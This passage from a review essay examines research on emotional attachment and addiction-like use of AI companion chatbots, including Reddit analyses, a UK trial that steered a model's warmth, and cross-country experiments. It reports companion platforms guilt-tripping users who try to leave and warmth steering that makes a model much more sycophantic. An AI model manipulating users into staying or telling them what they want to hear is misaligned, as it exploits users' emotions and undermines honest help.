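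Separation distress has better support. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that some users grieve when an update changes a companion's personality. The secure base is the hardest mark to establish. Researchers would have to show that users take on more difficult things when a companion is available than when it isn't, and users' reports that it gives them confidence would not be enough. Researchers would also have to find all four marks in the same people, because closeness in one group of users and grief in another would not show that either group had formed a bond.

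De Freitas's argument therefore makes attachment in the strict sense plausible for some companion users, which is more than the 12 studies in the review by Impram and colleagues established. His argument doesn't justify using "attachment" for a feeling of closeness, as some surveys do. It also doesn't support the addiction label, because De Freitas says that attachment need not be harmful and that not every user becomes addicted. He distinguishes secure attachment from a dysfunctional kind, which may develop when a companion responds inconsistently.

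*When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* takes this distinction further by proposing a condition called "AI attachment dysregulation". It hypothesizes that the problem is an inability to adapt when a particular relationship with an AI changes, and that this inability predicts lasting distress better than general dependence on AI does. Under this hypothesis, a very strong bond could be harmless. The editorial states that the condition is not an established syndrome.

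A long conversation with an AI companion may not be a sign of attachment. De Freitas reports an audit of five major companion platforms, which found that all of them used manipulative tactics, such as making users feel guilty, when users signalled that they were about to leave. Someone who stays for another half hour may therefore be attached or may just find it awkward to leave.

### Users who describe themselves as addicted

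Shen and colleagues agree with critics of "ChatGPT addiction" that researchers shouldn't turn everyday behaviour into a disorder, but they point out that leaving real problems undiagnosed also does damage. To find such problems, they searched Reddit for posts about addiction to AI chatbots and kept 334 posts and comments from 14 communities in which people described their own addictive use.

Of these, 197 mentioned symptoms. The table shows the most common ones, with Griffiths's terms where they apply. One entry can count in several rows.

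| Symptom | Entries | Share of the 197 |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | 109 | 55% |
| Conflict | 63 | 32% |
| Difficulty managing emotions | 47 | 24% |
| Relapse | 45 | 23% |
| Withdrawal | 38 | 19% |
| Mood modification | 28 | 14% |

The conflict and relapse rows matter most here because they come closest to the harm and impaired control that the critics ask for. One user kept deleting and reinstalling the app, had lost interest in old hobbies and felt physical pain in the chest when doing anything else. Another wrote that making up characters and stories all day was seriously interfering with schoolwork. Both users are much more like the student than the bus driver.

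Drexel University's *Teens Are Becoming Concerned About Their Attachment to AI Chatbots* describes a similar analysis of 318 posts by teenagers, which found evidence of all six of Griffiths's components. Matt Namvarpour, who led the research, says the pattern of conflict, withdrawal and relapse suggests "more than just frequent or enthusiastic use".

Both studies rely on what people chose to write about themselves. Nobody interviewed the Reddit users or checked whether their grades had fallen. The three people who coded the entries for Shen and colleagues had backgrounds in computer science, not clinical psychology. The team looked specifically for people who called their use addictive, so the percentages don't measure how common addiction is among users in general. Even in this group, only about a third of the entries with symptoms mentioned conflict, although people may leave things out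 of a short post.

The posts are fairly convincing evidence that the problem exists. Someone who has repeatedly failed to quit, and whose schoolwork is suffering, seems to have more than a liking for the product. But the posts don't show that a high salience score in a survey identifies such a person. Tolerance, one of the three signs that Hwang and colleagues measured, isn't on the list of symptoms that Shen and colleagues report.

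The three patterns they found also complicate the link between addiction and seeing a companion as a person, because users can evidently become preoccupied with a chatbot without having a relationship with it. In the largest group, "Escapist Roleplay" (125 cases), users became absorbed in fictional worlds and characters. In "Pseudosocial Companion" (86 cases), they formed a strong emotional attachment to the chatbot. The remaining 13 cases were "Epistemic Rabbit Holes", in which users were drawn to the endless pursuit of information. Among the entries with symptoms, salience was more common in roleplay (66%) than in companionship (47%), while difficulty managing emotions was more common in companionship (36% against 17%).

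Shen and colleagues attribute all three patterns to the "AI Genie", their term for users' ability to get exactly what they want with very little effort. This explanation doesn't depend on whether the chatbot seems human or seems to think. Three users in the companionship group were drawn in by knowing that an AI can't be hurt, which let them say things they would have kept from a friend. They would presumably score low on perceived experience yet count among the most dependent.

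## Does making an AI more human-like cause attachment?

Only experiments that vary how human-like a chatbot is can show whether human-likeness causes attachment. Surveys and interviews don't do this, and neither did the four-week follow-up of people who used a plain chatbot.

If people become attached because an AI seems human, adding human-like cues should increase attachment. If perceived agency matters more, those cues should have little effect unless they also make the AI seem to think, remember and act for itself. If users' own needs matter most, attachment should depend more on how much people want company than on which version of a chatbot they get.

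Two sets of experiments from December 2025 come closest to testing these predictions. In a British trial, people became somewhat more attached to versions of a chatbot that acted as if they were building a relationship with the user. In an international experiment, making a chatbot more human-like led people to write more but did not make them trust it more. These effects seemed to differ between countries.

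### A chatbot with five degrees of warmth

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) describe the British trial in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They created the different versions of the chatbot by adjusting the model's internal activity rather than writing different instructions for each.

A language model converts a conversation into long lists of numbers and transforms them through many layers before it chooses the next word. Changing these numbers changes what the model writes. The researchers used about 16,000 pairs of replies, one warm and personal and the other cold and formal, to train a "steering vector", another list of numbers. Adding the vector to the numbers at one layer makes warm replies more likely, and subtracting it makes cold ones more likely.

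A multiplier, λ, sets the strength of the steering. If A is the normal activity at that layer and v is the vector, the steered model continues from A + λv. The trial used λ values of -1, -0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. At 0, the model, Llama 3.1, behaves as usual.

Written instructions can also make a chatbot warmer, but users can undo them by telling it to act more like a tool. In simulated conversations, these requests shifted the style of models with written instructions by about four points on a ten-point scale, but hardly changed the steered model. Without steering, people who disliked their version could have changed it by asking during the four-week trial.

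Kirk and colleagues call the warm versions "relationship-seeking". They displayed a personality, made jokes, expressed emotions and claimed to have had their own experiences. They also revealed more about themselves as a conversation went on and showed interest in the relationship. The "relationship-avoiding" versions were formal and impersonal.

The main trial began with 2,028 UK adults, who resembled the national population in age, gender and ethnicity. The researchers randomly assigned each person one version to talk to for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 1,820 participants reached the last session. The researchers also randomly assigned half the participants to talk about personal matters, such as health or relationships, and the other half to debate UK policy. Half had a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations, and half had one that started afresh each time.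 In a parallel study, 1,506 other people had a single conversation and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

Only a third of the people in the main trial had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year, so the trial shows how attachment might begin among the general public. Most earlier evidence comes from people who had already chosen an AI companion.

### What the warmer versions changed

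The table shows how much higher people scored, on scales from 0 to 100, if they had one of the two relationship-seeking versions rather than one of the two relationship-avoiding ones.

| Outcome | What participants rated | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the AI as a friend | whether it was more like a tool or a friend | 14.5 |
| AI seeming conscious | how conscious AI assistants seem in conversation | 11.0 |
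| Feeling understood | feeling connected to the AI, and that it understood them and was aware of their thoughts | 10.3 |
| Separation distress | sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 |
| Future companionship | how likely they were to seek company from AI | 5.8 |
| AI being conscious | whether AI assistants really are conscious and have feelings | 4.9 |
| Reliance | wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions, and using its advice | 2.7 |
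| Self-disclosure | comfort in sharing personal thoughts | 2.5 |

All these differences are statistically significant, though those for reliance and self-disclosure only just are. In the trial by Guingrich and Graziano, people's wish for company predicted how human Replika seemed to them. That wish can't explain the differences here, because Kirk and colleagues assigned the versions at random. The chatbot's behaviour must have caused at least part of the attachment.

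The effects were largest on how people saw the AI and smaller on how attached they became to it. This is expected because a chatbot that jokes and asks about your family is more like a friend than one that doesn't. Feeling understood is also partly a perception of the AI. One item used to measure it, about the AI being aware of what the user is thinking or feeling, closely resembles the mutual awareness items in the survey by Hwang and colleagues.

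Separation distress is the only outcome in the table that clearly matches one of Bowlby's four marks of attachment. Reliance is the closest to seeking comfort, and it barely changed. No outcome covers the secure base. The trial therefore shows that a chatbot's behaviour can make people sadder to part from it, which is much less than a full attachment bond. Participants were also not very sad, as their average rating was just below the midpoint of the scale.

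The topic of conversation affected reliance much more than the chatbot's manner did. People who discussed personal matters scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than those who debated policy, about three times the effect of the warmer versions. This gap grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. Someone who brings their problems to a chatbot every day may come to rely on it for advice even if it is quite formal.

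The comparison in the table is also with chatbots the researchers deliberately made cold, not with ordinary chatbots, so some of the difference may arise because the cold versions put people off.

### Why more warmth did not always mean more attachment

Attachment peaked at the moderate setting, 0.5, and was lower at the strongest setting, 1, so adding human cues did not always increase attachment. How engaging people found the chatbot, how much they saw it as a friend and how much they wanted AI companionship in future followed the same pattern. The differences in the table average the two warm settings, so they understate the effect of the moderate one.

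Kirk and colleagues compare this with the "uncanny valley", the idea that robots become unsettling when they look almost but not quite human. A friendly, slightly funny chatbot may be pleasant, but one that gushes or talks about its childhood goes beyond what people expect from a machine. The participants who objected when the chatbot Day claimed to have eaten lunch had a similar reaction.

This explanation is plausible, but the trial did not vary emotional display and invented experiences separately, so it can't show which put people off. The researchers did rule out a simpler explanation, that strong steering made the chatbot incoherent. In a preliminary study, 297 people rated conversations at different steering strengths and found the strongly steered versions about as coherent as the others.

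The same study provides some evidence against the simplest version of the human-likeness view. Participants rated the chatbot on six pairs of words, including robot-like/human-like, cold/warm and tool/friend, and the average rating rose steadily with the strength of steering. People therefore seem to have found the strongest setting the warmest and most human-like, yet those who used it for a month were less attached than those who used the moderate setting. However, because the score averages all six ratings, the rating for human-likeness alone may have levelled off earlier.

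Belief that AI really is conscious also kept rising up to the strongest setting. But people at that setting were less attached to their AI, so attachment doesn't simply follow from such a belief.

The trial had only two warm settings, too few to locate the peak precisely, but the peak probably isn't far from the level of the chatbots people already use. Kirk and colleagues had another model score the replies of 100 AI models released between 2023 and 2025, and found that relationship-seeking behaviour increased by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model corresponded to a setting of about 0.28, between the unsteered version and the moderate one.

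### Liking less and wanting more

The trial also measured how these effects changed over the four weeks. Kirk and colleagues interpret the changes using a distinction from addiction research between liking, the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting, the drive to seek or continue it. The two usually occur together, but they can occur separately, as when a smoker craves cigarettes they no longer enjoy.

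After every conversation, participants rated how likeable and engaging the chatbot was. In the first session, they found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the difference was only 4 points. The relationship-seeking versions had lost about three points as people got a little bored with them, and the relationship-avoiding ones had gained slightly more than that as others got used to their formality.

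The researchers measured wanting by separation distress. It rose by 1.9 points a week on average, and rose for the cold versions too. The increase was only slightly steeper for warmer versions. For example, the gap between the moderately cold version and the moderately warm one grew by about 0.6 points a week, which was barely significant.

Most of the rise came in the last week. The item was "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". In the first three weeks, "finished" meant a weekend off, but in the fourth it meant that the conversations were over for good. The late rise may therefore reflect the permanent ending rather than a steadily growing bond. Some people may also have been sorry to lose a pleasant daily routine, or the paid work.

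Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that it is also normal in human relationships for attachment to grow while excitement fades. They argue that the difference is whether people feel understood. Partners in a good relationship usually understand each other better over time, but participants felt less understood by the chatbot each week, by 1.7 points on average, and the decline was faster for the warmer versions. This supports the researchers' claim that the chatbot made people want something it didn't provide, though participants with warm versions still felt more understood overall than those with cold ones.

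The researchers then estimated each participant's trends in liking and wanting, and sorted people by whether each trend went up or down.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

Kirk and colleagues see signals of dependency in the 23.0% whose wanting rose as their liking fell. They estimate one additional case of this pattern for every 23 people who use a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. A rough calculation from their figures gives rates of about 25% for users of the relationship-seeking versions and 21% for users of the relationship-avoiding ones. There was one additional case for every 11 people who used a relationship-seeking version and discussed personal matters, compared with those who used a relationship-avoiding version and debated policy.

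The classification uses only the direction of the trends in enjoyment and sadness, so someone who was slightly bored by the end and a bit sorry to stop counts as much as someone with a large change in both. About a fifth of those with a deliberately cold chatbot also showed this pattern, so the 23.0% is not the share of people who became dependent on a chatbot in a month. The difference between 25% and 21% is more informative because it comes from random assignment, and it is small.

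The trial also found little of the harm that critics require before calling something an addiction. After four weeks, people who used warm and cold versions did not differ significantly in emotional health (mainly wellbeing, anxiety and depression) or social health (loneliness and social connection). The warm versions put people in a slightly better mood after each conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month and did not improve their general wellbeing. Kirk and colleagues think the main risk for most people may be that conversations with AI take time away from better things, and point out that vulnerable users may be at greater risk.

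### Saying goodbye

Questionnaires can exaggerate attachment because ticking a box about being sad takes little effort, so the trial ended with a test of behaviour. Participants learned that the servers were about to shut down and could either say goodbye to their chatbot or finish immediately. Their pay was fixed, so saying goodbye meant spending a little unpaid time, and 44% did so. They had reported much more separation distress than the rest, with an average of 65.6 points against 35.9, which suggests that the questionnaire measured something that affects behaviour.

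However, people are polite to machines, and some may have said goodbye out of habit. The odds of a goodbye were twice as high after a month as in the study with a single conversation, which implies that roughly 28% of people in that study said goodbye. Politeness or curiosity may therefore account for a good part of the 44%, but probably not all of it. The researchers did not assign people to the two studies at random, so the comparison is imperfect.

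The goodbyes provide weaker evidence than the questionnaires that warmth causes attachment. As expected, people were most likely to say goodbye to the moderately warm version, but many also said it to the coldest one, and it isn't clear why. On average, goodbye rates did not differ significantly between the warm and cold versions. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt more negative about the chatbot afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at the other settings.

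People who had used a warm chatbot for a month thought it more likely that they would seek company from AI in future, while a single conversation with one had no significant effect a month later. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about the UK AI Security Institute's research, describes the result as self-reinforcing loops of attachment and separation distress. The trial supports the part of this loop in which warm chatbots increase the wish for AI companionship, but it didn't measure whether people acted on that wish and became more attached as a result. People who felt sadder at parting also expressed more interest in future companionship, but this correlation doesn't show that one caused the other, because people who enjoy talking to AI would probably report both.

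### Human-like design in ten countries

The British trial changed the chatbot's whole manner. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) focused more directly on how human a chatbot seems in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*. They ran two studies with 3,500 people in total, the first in ten countries and the second, which varied the design, in six of those countries.

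In the first study, 1,100 people chatted with GPT-4o for about four minutes about everyday subjects such as food. About 68% found it somewhat or completely humanlike, and 75% rated it as conscious on a five-point scale. But fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness when asked an open-ended question about what had made it seem human or not. People wrote about how the conversation flowed (32%), whether the chatbot understood their perspective (24%) and how fast it replied (23%). These percentages are rough, because a language model sorted the answers and even two human coders often disagreed about them. Still, the contrast with the ratings is so large that many people who call a chatbot conscious when asked have probably not thought much about it.

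The researchers used these answers to design the second study, in which 2,400 people talked to one of four versions of the chatbot. The versions differed in how human the chatbot's presentation was and how sociable it was. With the more human presentation, the chatbot had a name such as Alex and a human emoji as its picture, used informal language, and varied the speed and length of its replies. The more sociable chatbot was warm and empathetic, asked personal follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style. Participants in all four groups knew they were talking to an AI.

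Compared with the least human-like version, human presentation alone raised ratings of human-likeness by 0.204 points on the five-point scale, and sociability alone raised them by 0.181. Both features together raised them by 0.386, almost exactly the sum and about a third of a standard deviation, based on the spread of ratings in the first study. Perceived intelligence, competence and consciousness did not change significantly.

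Even this modest effect varied by country. The most human-like version seemed significantly more human to people in Brazil, Germany and the United States, but not in Egypt, India or Japan. People in Egypt and India may have had less room to raise their ratings because they already found the ordinary chatbot very human-like. But this doesn't explain the results in Japan, where ratings started lower, or in Brazil, where they also started high but still rose.

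The most human-like version increased engagement. People sent it longer messages, and about a quarter of a standard deviation more of them. The chatbot also wrote more in the human-like conditions, which may have encouraged longer replies. Trust did not change, as measured by a game with real money. Participants could send up to 100 points to the chatbot, which received triple what they sent and decided how much to return. They sent almost exactly the same amount to the most and least human-like versions.

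Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found signs that these averages combine opposite reactions from users in different countries. In Brazil, human-like design made people more likely to agree that the chatbot would make a good friend, the question closest to attachment, and increased their trust and their wish to use it again. In Japan, the version with a human presentation but little sociability lowered all three. The researchers suggest that Japanese users, who are more familiar with human-like machines, may notice more quickly when one seems inauthentic.

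The country results are tentative. Each version had only about 100 users per country, so the study could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.4 standard deviations. The paper also plots 108 estimates, covering six outcomes, six countries and three versions. If human-like design had no effect, about five of these would still be significant by chance. Japanese users also did not find even the most human-like version significantly more human than the plainest one, so the Japanese result is not clear evidence of people rejecting something because it seemed human.

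This experiment doesn't rule out that human-likeness causes attachment. It measured engagement and trust after a few minutes of small talk, and people can trust a search engine without being attached to it, or become attached to someone they don't trust. The change in perceived human-likeness was also small. Even if one standard deviation more of human-likeness made people 0.3 standard deviations more attached, the most human-like version would have increased attachment by only about 0.1 standard deviations, too little for an experiment of this size to detect reliably.

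The British and international experiments both used text-only chatbots, so neither shows what a human voice would add. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) summarises a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which people used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. Both the mode and the type of conversation influenced how emotionally dependent they became. People who trusted the chatbot more or found it more socially attractive were also more likely to become dependent.

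### Which part of the behaviour matters?

The British trial shows that a chatbot's behaviour can cause some attachment, but not whether this happens because the chatbot seems human-like or because it seems to have agency. Jokes, simulated emotions and invented experiences are human cues. Showing an interest in the relationship and revealing more over time help build a relationship, and may also make the chatbot seem to have intentions. The steering vector increased or decreased all these behaviours together. The paper reports no ratings of how human-like participants found their chatbot over the month, or of whether they thought it could plan or remember.

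The trial measured whether people saw the AI as a friend. This perception had formed by the end of the first week and hardly changed afterwards, which fits research that Guingrich and Graziano cite showing that a relationship with an AI takes about a week of regular use to form. Separation distress rose later, mainly in the fourth week, so seeing the AI as a friend may have led to it. But the AI's warm behaviour could have caused both separately. To show that the perception matters, researchers would need to change it while keeping the AI's behaviour the same.

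Sycophancy is another possible explanation. Kirk and colleagues found that the steering vector also made the model more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. In standard tests, its sycophancy score rose from 37% at a setting of -1.5 to 89% at 1.5, a slightly wider range than the trial used. People tend to feel understood by someone who agrees with them, so agreement, rather than human-likeness, may explain part of the effect on feeling understood, and perhaps on sadness at parting.

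*CompanionSim* (Anthis, Díaz and Shelby, 2026) tested these ingredients separately using 2,240 simulated conversations, most of them designed around a single behaviour, such as claiming emotions, describing a personal history or validating the user's feelings. More than 4,000 people in two studies then read some of the conversations and rated the chatbot. Companionship behaviours made it seem slightly less likeable and trustworthy and, in the larger study, less humanlike. The average effects in that study were tiny, between 0.03 and 0.06 points. The clearest negative effect came from the chatbot claiming to be in a romantic relationship with the user, as when it began a factual answer with "Well, my darling".

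This finding fits the British result that very strong relationship-seeking puts people off. It also shows that adding human behaviour to a chatbot doesn't necessarily make it seem more human. But Anthis and colleagues did not measure attachment, and their participants were reading other people's conversations. A term of endearment that is absurd in the fourth message to a stranger might be welcome after six months. Readers also rated some real conversations from a Replika forum and found the chatbot in them less natural than the one in the simulated conversations, so what Replika's users saw in it was evidently not obvious to outsiders.

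The most useful evidence on agency comes from the British trial, in which Kirk and colleagues varied the chatbot's memory separately from its warmth. Memory is one of the seven capacities on the agency scale, and the interviews about Day suggested that it makes a chatbot seem like an independent party. Participants noticed the difference, since those whose chatbot could remember rated its memory at 83.6 out of 100, against 33.0 for the others. But memory had no significant effect on most outcomes. It increased how much people saw the AI as a friend by only 3.0 points, compared with 14.5 for warmth, and how conscious AI seemed by 4.5, compared with 11.0 for warmth.

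The impression of being remembered does not seem to explain why warmth increased attachment, as a defender of the agency view might argue. Warmth may create some of that impression, since among people whose chatbot remembered nothing, those with a warm version rated it 13.2 points more personalised. But real memory raised the impression of remembering by about 50 points, so if this impression made people attached, real memory should have had a much larger effect on attachment than warmth. Its effect was much smaller.

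This counts against memory as the main cause of attachment, at least over four weeks of short conversations, but not against agency in general. A chatbot that remembers a user's sister's name has much less agency than one that plans, disagrees and raises subjects unprompted. A proper test of the agency view would need to compare a chatbot that has these abilities but a flat, machine-like manner with a charming one that has none of them.

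## Do users have to believe that the AI has a mind?

Many people who are attached to an AI companion doubt that it feels anything. Hwang and colleagues surveyed Replika and Character.ai users, who on average rated their companion's capacity for experience at 3.38 out of 7 but their own attachment at 4.84. We would expect those two figures to be closer if people could only become attached to something they thought had feelings.

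The averages alone can't answer the question, because the most attached users may also be the ones who see the most feeling in their companion. There was some tendency of this kind, since perceived experience, like every other perception, had significant indirect links to attachment.

The four-week follow-up with a plain chatbot provides a better comparison, because the same people rated both the chatbot and their own companion. In the last week, they rated the chatbot's capacity for experience 0.90 points lower than their companion's, but their attachment to it was only 0.24 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. People can seemingly turn to a chatbot for comfort without seeing much feeling in it. However, relationship intensity, which covers whether the partner is irreplaceable, was still 0.81 points lower. Perhaps a bond with a particular individual requires the impression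 that it feels. But the plain chatbot also had no persona and only a few weeks of shared history, which may explain the gap just as well.

### Deep bonds and doubts about personhood

Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Companionship*, asked heavy users what they thought their chatbot was. They surveyed 101 users of ChatGPT and 101 users of Replika, all of whom had used the chatbot for over three hours a week for at least a month, and interviewed 15 people from each group. Users felt close to the chatbot and often treated it like a person, but hesitated to accept that it was one, a pattern the paper calls "bounded personhood".

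A 52-year-old man described himself as married to his Replika and expecting a virtual child with her. He found her more comfortable to talk to than most people, but he was "not ready" to believe that she truly had thoughts and emotions, and he thought humans should always take priority over AI. A ChatGPT user who doubted that the chatbot was alive said that deleting the app would still feel like "killing it".

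About half of the 15 Replika users interviewed attributed genuine human-like qualities to their companion, and the others were mostly ambivalent. The paper's abstract describes people as forming deep attachments while denying that chatbots have "real" human qualities, but this fits only some of the people interviewed. The interviews show that people can be deeply involved with a companion while doubting that it has a mind. They can't show whether the believers were more attached than the doubters, because the researchers didn't measure attachment and interviewed so few Replika users.

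The survey suggests that belief may matter. Replika users rated their chatbot as more sentient than ChatGPT users rated theirs, and they reported more love for it. Both differences were larger than one standard deviation. But Replika users had chosen a product designed for relationships, with an avatar and emotional language, and either the design or the choice could account for both differences.

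Only 28% of the Replika users thought that some existing AI was sentient, while 55% expected AI to become sentient in the future and 17% thought it never would. So most of these users did not think that today's AI can feel, though some may have made an exception for their own companion without noticing the inconsistency.

Most interviewees said the conversations felt real and natural while they were talking, but when they thought about what the chatbot was, they concluded that the conversations couldn't be real. If this feeling is enough for attachment, a user's considered opinion about AI may have little influence on whether they become attached.

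### Social responses without belief

The "computers are social actors" research of the 1990s suggests how this could happen. In one well-known experiment, which Lee and Hahn describe, people rated a computer's performance more highly when they answered the questions on that same computer than when they answered on paper or on a different computer. They seemed to be sparing its feelings, as most people would a colleague's. People also applied gender stereotypes to computers, although they knew that computers are not men or women.

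On this explanation, a man can wish his AI companion goodnight and feel guilty about ignoring its messages without having any opinion about whether it has a mind. He has learned to respond to friendly words in a certain way, and does so before he thinks about who or what produced them.

But the classic experiments measured small courtesies during a single session, not attachment. A user who misses a companion for weeks has had plenty of time to reflect, so an automatic response to social cues can at most explain how the attachment begins and why each conversation feels the way it does.

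The automatic response may also wear off. Hwang and colleagues cite evidence from 2023 that people no longer treat desktop computers, which many of the original experiments used, as social actors because the machines have become too mundane. If so, people do not respond socially to every machine that displays words, and familiarity can change their response. Chatbots could lose their effect too, but they give far more social cues than a 1990s computer did. Participants in the British trial also saw the AI as a friend about as much after four weeks as after one, though a month is short compared with the decades people have had to get used to desktop computers.

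Johanna Seibt and colleagues object to the assumption that people who treat a robot socially must be imagining human qualities in it. *Authenticity In The Age Of AI* (Lopez Torres, 2024) summarises their alternative, "sociomorphing", in which people correctly perceive the machine's non-human social capacities. A companion does answer, and many keep track of what the user has told them. A user who values this is neither mistaken about the companion nor responding without thought.

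Sociomorphing would help explain why perceived agency predicts the sense of a relationship better than perceived experience does. Users can see that a companion remembers and communicates, so they can agree with questionnaire items about these abilities without deciding whether it is conscious. They cannot check in the same way whether it feels pain or joy.

### Does believing in a mind change how people respond?

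The rival explanation is that people respond to a chatbot as a partner because they think, at least to some degree, that it has a mind. Lee and Hahn tried to separate this explicit attribution from the implicit attribution that the automatic explanation requires. They measured explicit attribution by asking participants directly. For implicit attribution, they used a cartoon in which a chatbot named Allen tells a white lie, saying he likes a gift he doesn't want. They counted participants as implicitly attributing a mind to Allen if they explained that he didn't want to hurt the giver's feelings, but not if they pointed to his algorithm.

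The table shows how effective people found Allen's messages, on a scale from 1 to 7. Allen asked everyone the same questions about a stressful event, and he also gave one group advice and another group sympathy.

| What Allen did | No implicit mind | Implicit mind | No explicit mind | Explicit mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only asked questions | 4.6 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| Also gave advice | 4.2 | 4.8 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
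| Also gave sympathy | 3.2 | 4.5 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

People who explicitly saw a mind in Allen rated his messages at least a point higher in every group. Implicitly attributing a mind to him made a clear difference only when he expressed sympathy. Presumably, someone who explains everything Allen does by his programming finds "I would feel the same way as you" hollow but can still find a good question useful.

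Of the 137 participants, 83 implicitly attributed a mind to Allen by explaining his white lie in terms of his thoughts or feelings. The paper reports that 82 people explicitly attributed a mind to him when asked directly and 55 did not, but the overall average for message effectiveness, 4.4, fits only if those two numbers are swapped. In that case, at least 28 people attributed a mind to Allen implicitly but not explicitly. The automatic explanation predicts this kind of split. However, the split may just reflect how people talk about cartoons, since they also explain a cartoon teapot's actions by its feelings.

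Lee and Hahn's explicit group included everyone whose average rating was above 3, although 4 was the neutral point on the scale, so it was not limited to firm believers. The results therefore suggest that people who don't rule out a mind tend to respond better to the chatbot. They don't show that being open to a mind causes the better response, because people who found Allen helpful may have credited him with more of a mind afterwards. The study also measured how useful people found a single conversation, which they could do without becoming attached.

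To find out whether believing that an AI has a mind has an effect, researchers have to change that belief. Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, tried to do this with 46 people recruited at places such as community fairs and a museum. Everyone chatted for 15 minutes with the same Replika, called Jackie. Beforehand, half read that Jackie simulated social functions "without any mind or emotion behind it", and the other half read that its warm personality came from a deep mind and emotion.

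Participants then rated Jackie's potential for bonding, which includes feeling in step with the companion and cared for by it, and for self-betterment, such as feeling inspired or fulfilled. Those who had read that Jackie had a mind saw significantly more potential for bonding, but not for self-betterment. The paper reports a difference in bonding of 0.42 points on a seven-point scale, although its other statistics imply about twice that. Even those who had read that Jackie had a mind gave an average bonding rating of only about 3, so few people saw Jackie as a likely companion.

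This is some of the most direct evidence that belief matters, but it is weak. The descriptions may not have changed what people believed. At the end, 12 of the 23 people who had read about Jackie's mind chose a description of Jackie as a warm, empathetic entity, compared with 6 of the 23 in the other group, and a gap this size could be due to chance. No group read a neutral description, so we can't tell whether the talk of a mind made Jackie more appealing or the denial of one made it less so. Only two participants regularly used an AI companion, so the results concern first impressions rather than attachment.

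Banks and Li also asked participants beforehand what they thought AI in general could do. People who thought AI could feel later saw more potential for bonding with Jackie, while people who thought it could think and plan saw more potential for self-betterment. This conflicts with the survey of companion users, in which perceived agency predicted warmth and closeness but perceived experience did not. The analysis used data from only 38 people, so it can't outweigh a survey of 303, but it is a reason to suspect that perceived experience matters, particularly before people know a companion well.

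### How many dimensions does a perceived mind have?

To claim that agency matters and experience doesn't, one has to assume that people perceive the two separately, as Gray and colleagues found. But Hwang and colleagues also cite studies that found one, three or five dimensions of mind perception.

Ratings of perceived agency and perceived experience tend to rise and fall together. They correlated at 0.48 in Banks and Li's study. Lee and Hahn asked two questions about each, and the four questions had an internal consistency of 0.87, which implies an average correlation of about 0.63 between them. People who thought Allen could think therefore also tended to think he could feel.

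If users have only one general impression of how much mind a companion has, the agency and experience scales would both measure that impression, and agency would predict the sense of a relationship better only because its questions measure it better. The experience question "My AI companion is capable of feeling hungry" is a poor measure, since even someone who sees a great deal of mind in a chatbot may answer no. The claim about agency would then be wrong, and what mattered would be perceiving a mind at all.

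If perceiving a mind has two dimensions, agency and experience, it makes sense to claim that agency matters and experience doesn't, but the survey firmly supports only the part about agency. With the other perceptions held constant, one more point of perceived experience was associated with 0.10 more points of parasocial interaction, compared with 0.27 for agency. The figure for experience narrowly missed statistical significance, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 0.2, a range that includes the significant coefficient for anthropomorphism (0.15). For mutual awareness, connection and coordination, the coefficients for experience were close to zero or slightly negative, so the evidence that experience doesn't matter is stronger for those measures.

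The experience scale would have a different problem if people perceive minds along three dimensions. Banks and Li mention a model by Weisman and colleagues that divides mental capacities into body, heart and mind. Hunger and pain would presumably belong to the body, and joy and pride to the heart, but the experience scale averages them all. A woman who is sure that her companion is fond of her and equally sure that it never gets hungry would get a middling score. If she is attached because she believes it is fond of her, the average would partly hide that belief.

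Bertram Malle's three dimensions of mind, which Banks and Li also describe, are affective capacities, social and moral capacities, and capacities for dealing with reality. These would divide the agency scale. Its items on memory and planning seem to belong to the last dimension, but those on understanding how others are feeling and trying to do the right thing sound social and moral. Agency may therefore predict a bond because users feel that the companion understands them and means well. That explanation would be quite close to the view that people become attached because the companion seems like a caring person, and it would have little to do with planning or independence.

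If there are five dimensions, each of the two scales would probably mix several impressions, so comparing them would tell us little about which impression mattered. Hwang and colleagues could look into this using the answers they already have, because their questionnaire has a separate question for each of 17 capacities. They could check how these capacities group together among companion users and which of them predict attachment.

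Even with better scales, users could still say that an AI seems to have a mind without believing that it has one. In the British trial, the warmer chatbots raised ratings of how conscious AI seems more than twice as much as they raised belief that it is conscious. A user who rates a companion's joy at 5 out of 7 may believe that it feels joy, or may only be describing how it comes across.

### Do reminders weaken attachment?

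If attachment depends on believing that the AI has a mind, reminding users that it is a machine should weaken the attachment. If attachment is an automatic response to social cues, or a response to what the companion visibly does, reminders should make little difference. So far, researchers have argued about reminders more than they have tested them.

Linnea Laestadius, who led the earlier analysis of Replika users' forum posts, and Celeste Campos-Castillo published an opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026. The Independent gives its title as "Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky". According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they point out that users already know their chatbot isn't human. The interviews with Replika users support this. The man who called himself married to his Replika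 also called their life together "make-believe". A reminder would tell such users nothing new.

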